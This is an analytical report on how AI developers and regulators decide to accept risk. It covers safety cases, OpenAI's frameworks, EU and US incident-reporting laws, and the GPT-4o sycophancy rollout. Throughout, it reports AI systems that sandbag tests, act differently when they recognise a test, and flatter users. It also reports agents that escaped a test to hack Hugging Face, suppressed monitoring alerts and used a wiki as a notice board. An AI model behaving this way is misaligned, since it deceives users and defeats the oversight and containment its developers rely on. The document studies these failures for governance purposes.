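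A developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. If that is impossible, it makes the harm less likely or less severe. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In the paper's example, a developer can't remove every fact relevant to biological weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests, and then to reason about safety rules before answering.

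The paper's example ends with the risk owner accepting that training on human ratings may make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. This side effect of the safeguard is a separate risk from the remaining danger of weapons advice. Accepting one does not mean accepting the other, so the record needs an entry for each.

Under UK safety law, a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and its owner may refuse a further precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose 40,000 of the pharmacy's monthly conversations mention a new symptom. At a minute each, checking them would take about 670 hours, or the work of four or five pharmacists. If this caught 8 of 10 missed emergencies, the chain could hardly call the cost grossly disproportionate. Checking all 2 million conversations would take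 more than 200 pharmacists and find at most 2 more emergencies, so the chain could reasonably refuse. Under ALARP, the chief pharmacist must therefore ask for the smaller check before she accepts the remaining risk.

The complaint about timing is persuasive, but the paper does not show that a complete case for a real frontier model is feasible. Its example covers weapons advice and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, but it draws its evidence from published research and leaves parts of the argument to be filled in. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from engineering may work poorly for systems this uncertain.

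### Bias, probabilities and tests that look like tests

A team that sets out to prove its system safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and the safety case then becomes a document that confirms a decision already made. Engineers call this problem "paper safety", a term that Feakins and colleagues take from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a version of this objection by Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk.

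They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. That answers his point about evidence, but the people who collect it may still want the release, so someone else has to look for reasons to refuse. One proposal is to review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection rules out using both. At the pharmacy, the independent reviewer could spend a day writing the best case against version 43, and the chief pharmacist would have to answer it in A-13.

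Uncertain probabilities are harder to deal with. Engineers usually estimate a risk from the probability and severity of a harm. The pharmacy can do this roughly because emergencies happen every day, but nobody has comparable data on a model helping to start an epidemic. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a harm is so severe that its severity is treated as infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite, and the estimate can no longer be used to compare precautions.

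Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the risk owner considers whether to take the next precaution instead of estimating the overall risk. This helps the owner choose between safeguards, but still requires some idea of how much each one would reduce the risk. ALARP also can't show that the activity is tolerable, so an organisation needs a risk limit above which it refuses to proceed, even if every further precaution is too expensive.

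Test results are weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI has found that models can behave differently in tests than in live use, and that the direction of the difference is hard to predict. It adds that a test environment that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A safety case that reuses last year's tests may therefore rest on weaker evidence than it did then, even if the scores have not changed.

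Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, comparing results with live use, and relying on other safeguards where they can't trust the results. If a model might deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a test method that overcomes this or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Developers can make a cautious estimate of an ability by assuming that the model has it. This approach is less useful for a model's intentions, because a developer that assumed the worst about them could not release any model.

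An outside team from Apollo Research will soon assess four claims of this kind at OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If models can recognise tests, the evidence for the second claim is weaker, but the evidence for the other three may still hold. The claims are not fully independent, however, because a monitor that misses the reasoning behind subversion may also miss the attempts, and the record of internal use would then show none.

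### OpenAI's rules for accepting risk

Under OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, the company scored each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The board could veto decisions.

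The April 2025 version relies more on judgment. It covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may release a model with "High" ability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" ability needs such safeguards during development as well. OpenAI now measures what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards work, so the new rule is not simply looser. But readers cannot check it against a published score, as they could the old one, because no published number defines "sufficiently".

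A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and the remaining risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board may reverse that decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

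This arrangement clearly names a risk owner, but most of the checks on his decisions depend on him. Company leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. In the pharmacy, by contrast, the digital director cannot release a version with an unmet condition until the chief pharmacist signs. At OpenAI, one person can hold both roles, so only the board can overrule him. He also answers for the company's commercial success.

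For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of ability, and its reasons for the release decision. For models above the High threshold, it also promises to publish information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, within limits.

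In May 2026 OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The newer framework covers somewhat smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A pharmacy assistant that misses ten emergencies a month is still far outside its scope, so a deployer cannot treat the provider's acceptance of the remaining risk as its own.

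The governance framework sorts abilities into three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and weapons closely match the older High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better safeguard against it than testing before release. Feakins and colleagues compare developers' tiers with the safety integrity levels used in engineering, which industry standards usually define. AI developers still define their own tiers.

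OpenAI also applies safety margins. It has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones. The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks with the elements of sound risk acceptance.

| Element | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Stated risk | Descriptions of how severe harm could occur, and an assessment of the risk that remains |
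| Evidence and safeguards | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports |
| Owner | The chief executive or a person he designates |
| Conditions | A written justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold |
| Expiry | No end date; for its most capable models, a decision every six months on whether to update the public report |
| Dissent | A record of the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but no rule on minority views |
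| Reopening | For models under the EU's AI Act, a new assessment after, for example, a material change in abilities, riskier use or a serious incident |

The six-monthly decision is weaker than an expiry date because the system keeps running unless someone objects, whereas an expired acceptance forces the release authority to stop the system or find someone willing to sign again. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed since the last one, but the risk can grow without such a change, for example when attackers learn to get around a filter. OpenAI lists riskier use and serious incidents as separate grounds for an update, but someone has to notice them first.

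OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026 it was still looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. The link to the framework in *Path to Astra* went to the announcement of the 2025 version.

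OpenAI had meanwhile tightened its controls and paused much of the work on Astra, but it went ahead with some training and testing that met the new standards (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Setting safeguards case by case may well have satisfied the purpose of OpenAI's rule, but the promised update would have let outsiders see the standard before the company applied it. Press coverage in November still described the framework as in use, for example Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

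### Reviews from training to release

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI moved some of its decisions about accepting risk to an earlier stage. In August it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly meets Feakins and colleagues' call in March for an earlier start.

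OpenAI hopes that such documentation will eventually become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. That doubt is reasonable, but until OpenAI says how much rigour is enough, readers can't tell when a safety case is too weak for a run to continue.

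The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should clean the training data, penalise models that cheat, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks progress. Test results are weaker evidence when a model knows it is being tested, and such a limit would make acceptance depend on how often that happens. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that satisfies them still needs separate decisions about internal use and public release.

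OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes these decisions as a sequence. A model begins in research, moves to internal use by employees, and may then be released to the public. It needs a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is least sure of the model's alignment then. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

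Employees can later give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the system and live monitoring. A decision to accept the remaining risk during research therefore cannot carry over to internal use, because the main safeguard behind that decision is gone.

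OpenAI says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, but "may" gives outsiders little assurance that either will happen. The move from research to internal use probably needs the firmest rule, because the public sees no release or system card at that point. A simple rule would be for the advisory group to review every such move for models above the High threshold.

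Between reviews, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, Help Net Security reports, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. Once someone gives the order, a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds, IT之家 reports. Most of the delay therefore comes from people, who may take up to an hour before they have to pause the activity.

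### Other developers and the pledge to pause

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written safety cases into their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan that year was to escalate high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the board's members. At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve a response plan. A council has more kinds of expertise than a single executive, but it is harder to tell who accepted the risk when any of several bodies could have approved the plan.

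Early frameworks limited the risk a company could accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these frameworks set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, and its current Responsible Scaling Policy relies on Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' risks.

The best argument for such a change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from companies that take fewer precautions. A company that foresees this may also break its pledge, and an honest report could then be more useful than a pledge nobody believes.

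Critics can answer that a pledge matters most when keeping it is expensive. Readers can learn about a risk from a report, but the company still chooses how much risk to accept, under the commercial pressure that the pledge was meant to counter. Who is right depends partly on whether outsiders can force a company to act on an unfavorable report. If they can't, replacing the pledge with reports removes a limit on the company and gives outsiders only information in return.

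OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception for competition. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make any use of the exception visible, but they still allow standards to fall step by step, since each company could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one.

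OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both held back training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses show that companies can hold back training despite competition, though a delay of a few weeks gives up much less than an indefinite halt.

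OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

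The companies would also need a common measure of ability. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published results for its models, but InfoCom notes that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A rival could not yet use them to tell whether its model had reached the same level.

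## What laws require

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly apply rules they wrote themselves when deciding how much risk to accept, but laws are starting to constrain those decisions. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 bind the developers of the most capable models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and the EU's duties for "high-risk" systems begin in December 2027. Australia has only announced plans. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

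### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has systemic risk. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against cyberattack. The text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also requires the provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

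The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Under the Code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. The company chooses the threshold itself. It defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept. It adds a safety margin because tests may underestimate what a model can do and attackers may get around its safeguards. If any systemic risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or restrict the model, and then assess the risk again.

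The company explains its decision in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers why the company judged the risk acceptable, how it reached the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. The chief pharmacist's A-13 contains much the same information for a far smaller risk. The company must update the report if it has grounds to think its reasons no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so a model can go on sale before any regulator has agreed that its risk is acceptable.

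The Code also divides responsibility for systemic risk into four tasks. A board committee might oversee how the company handles risk, while the heads of research and product manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and cannot also run research or product development. Internal or external auditors provide assurance. This separates the people who create a risk from those who check it. The Code does not require one named person to accept the risk, so a company can comply and still leave it unclear who decided to accept it.

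The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm.

| What the incident led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

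The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the chain of events, the company's response and the root cause. They should also include any related near misses that the company has found, but a near miss alone does not have to be reported. According to act legal, the Commission has published a template and said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

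The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, but a regulator can check a date much more easily than it can judge whether a company looked hard enough.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. These duties concern the finished system, and reports go to national authorities instead of the AI Office. The duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

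The provider of a high-risk system will have to test it against thresholds set in advance, judge the residual risk acceptable, and document both steps. It will have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days of a death and 2 days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that wants to roll back quickly should therefore first save a copy of the faulty version, as the pharmacist on call did in I-57.

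The pharmacy's assistant might count as high-risk if the chain used it to triage emergencies. Under the Act, a company that builds a system and runs it under its own name is that system's provider, even if it bought the model from someone else. The chain might then have to file the report itself.

However, I-57 would not qualify as a serious incident. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The father recovered, so the authorities would learn of this level 1 incident only if the chain reported it voluntarily.

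According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft would require reports of rights infringements only when they are significant and large in scale. An example is credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. A biased system's rejection of one applicant would probably not have to be reported, even though it may be the first sign of a wider fault.

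### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they consider those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how they respond to incidents. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model.

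California can enforce a company's own promises by seeking up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can relax its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Under a law like this, a developer could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, if it explained why.

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents, Fischer and Presta report. All three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury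 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which counts only if further conditions are met.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that a new state office in New York, called DIGIT, will monitor incidents and enforce the state's law. The paper also lists regular audits among the law's requirements, but it links to an early draft of the bill, which may differ from the final text. Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. If these audits check whether companies followed their frameworks, they will provide evidence that is largely missing today.

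### Australia's proposals

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would introduce laws governing frontier AI companies operating in the country. The same day, it released a review of how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish a safety framework, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

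These are proposals, and the government has published no draft law or start date. It has not defined a frontier company or a notifiable incident, or said how quickly a company would have to report. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour, which could cover more than the American laws do.

The table shows where each law applies to the links between findings and decisions.

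| Law and status | Test to release | Incident to report | Acceptance to record | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (Act in force, Code voluntary) | Signatory goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Reasons and conditions in the model report | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Tests against thresholds set in advance | To a national authority within 2 to 15 days | Documented judgment that the residual risk is acceptable | Outside certification for some systems |
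| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developer follows its own published framework | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Published summary of the risk assessment | Framework describes any use of outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety protocols and testing procedures | Within 72 hours | Published framework | No annual audit like the one in Illinois |
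| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Published framework | Within 72 hours | Published framework | Annual, from 2028 |
| Australia (proposed) | Companies would manage serious risks | "Rapidly", with no deadline yet | Published framework | Independent evaluation |

None of these laws requires a company to trace an incident back to the release decision that allowed it, or to test the next version for the same fault. The EU Code comes closest, because it can require a company to revise its reasons for accepting a risk after an incident.

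### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach led to a notice to the EU authorities but no mandatory report in California. Californian officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

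Arnold and Llerena explain that the breach caused no deaths or injuries and little financial loss, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. That kind requires a model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

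The second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on set tasks and had not planned an attack on a real company. It is less clear whether the agents deceived anyone or used every means they could find to complete the task. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach was arguably not reportable. They also find the rule circular, because officials often need a report before they can tell whether a model deceived its developer.

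*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission of similar incidents before making them public. Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to do so. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. By signing the Code, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI had at least committed to reporting them.

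It is also unclear whether the Act covers models under test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* notes that Article 55 expressly covers risks from developing a model. The exemption also seems to apply to only one of the two models in the breach, because OpenAI had already released the other.

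The official's reading is awkward because a developer would have no duty under the Act until its safeguards had failed, even if its model had nearly escaped. If a court instead held that Article 55 covers development, the Commission could ask about a weak test environment before a model escaped from it.

In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission considered their voluntary accounts insufficient. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, although some reports already call this an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal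 proceedings in December or January. The Commission has found no violation so far. It could fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Besides the breach, another OpenAI incident reached Brussels. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about agents that used a German wiki as a notice board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A spokesperson declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI took to report the incident.

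### California's suit against OpenAI

California did not treat the breach as a reportable incident, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and calls the breach one of "80 known incidents". He also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

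Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general.

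According to the press reports, the suit relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. A company can therefore stay below the reporting threshold in SB 53 and still face a claim that it tested its models carelessly. If Bonta wins, a court could order safeguards that SB 53 does not require. But a lawsuit is a slow way to learn about a fault. This one began four months after the breach, by which time OpenAI had published its own account.

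The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is less likely to help. It requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

### The case for wider reporting

GovAI makes seven proposals. Mandatory reporting would cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. Governments would try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried them out and shared the lessons with the rest of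 the industry.

The first two proposals would have removed most of the doubt about the Hugging Face breach. As the table shows, no current law ensures that an incident leads to a tested repair, a gap the last proposal would fill.

The argument for including near misses is that they offer the same lessons as disasters, but earlier and more often. If one escape in a hundred caused serious harm, a regulator that heard only about serious harm would probably learn nothing from the first several dozen escapes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near misses as incidents partly for this reason. It lists uses for the reports that include preventing repeats, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance, and it draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries.

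Reports about internal use matter because developers usually use their strongest models inside the company first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to ask how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Officials could then tell whether a breach came from a surprising ability or an ordinary mistake in securing the test.

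Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend beyond developers. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so the businesses that use the model would have to report too. The pharmacy chain might then have to report I-57, and other pharmacies could check their own symptom lists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and a channel for the public, through which the woman whose father had slurred speech could have reported the assistant herself.

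Developers have acknowledged some of this need. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that managing these risks depends on getting useful information to the right people in time. It is harder to agree on what the law should require companies to tell the state.

### The case against

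Reporting an incident takes time when staff are busiest. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns that the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems is extensive and the deadlines are short. One event can also trigger duties under several EU laws, although the AI Act has provisions to limit the overlap. A frontier developer has enough staff for this work, but a small deployer might have to take an engineer off the repair to fill in the form. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has contained the incident. For less urgent events, they would accept periodic reports.

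The risk of liability is harder to deal with. Latham & Watkins notes that companies may face civil claims from affected users as well as fines. California's suit gives companies another reason to worry, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. By looking for faults and publishing them, a company may supply evidence against itself that would not exist if it had never looked. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

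Australia is considering "limited use" protections, which would restrict how the government could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. It is difficult to encourage honesty without excusing carelessness, but a reasonable compromise would be to protect the report itself while letting regulators and victims use evidence they obtain elsewhere. The protection should lapse if a company hides facts or fails to make the repairs it promised. A company might still prefer not to look for faults, so the law would also need to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

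Critics can also argue that regulators would learn little from many reports. Arnold and Llerena write that current state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Matias and Zhang write that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so reports from two companies may not be comparable. A wider duty could produce many such summaries. If the pharmacy chain had to report every alert from an automated monitor as a possible near miss, regulators would struggle to find the few real near misses.

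This is a strong objection to a vague definition of a near miss, such as any event that "could have caused harm". A law could instead list events that staff can recognise without guessing at the consequences, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test, using a password nobody gave it, or switching off its own monitoring. Companies would have to report these events even if nobody was harmed, and would not have to decide whether the model had meant to deceive anyone. The list would need regular changes, and Arnold and Llerena would let regulators drop a type of event once they understand it well.

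## Case reports of release decisions

Current laws leave most release decisions to developers. Outsiders usually learn how a developer decides only when a release goes badly or a model is held back, because the developer then has to explain itself. Five cases between April 2025 and November 2026 have enough public explanation, most of it from the companies, to trace at least part of how people got from what they knew to what they decided.

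### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

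OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to training. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model agree more. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

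Before the launch, results from OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some of the OpenAI specialists who spend time talking to each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

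The company then had to decide whether the testers' doubts alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It does not name the person who decided.

A larger trial would have reduced the effect of chance, but it would not have exposed the fault. If people like being flattered, a measure of whether they like the update rewards flattery, however many of them take part.

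The testers' doubts may look like a clear warning only in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about most updates, blocking this one would have seemed arbitrary. OpenAI could instead have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers to write down what felt wrong, and compared the old and new versions on those points. This would have turned their unease into a finding that a decision-maker could weigh against the trial.

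By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The quick partial fix was sensible because a full rollback could not protect users until the next day.

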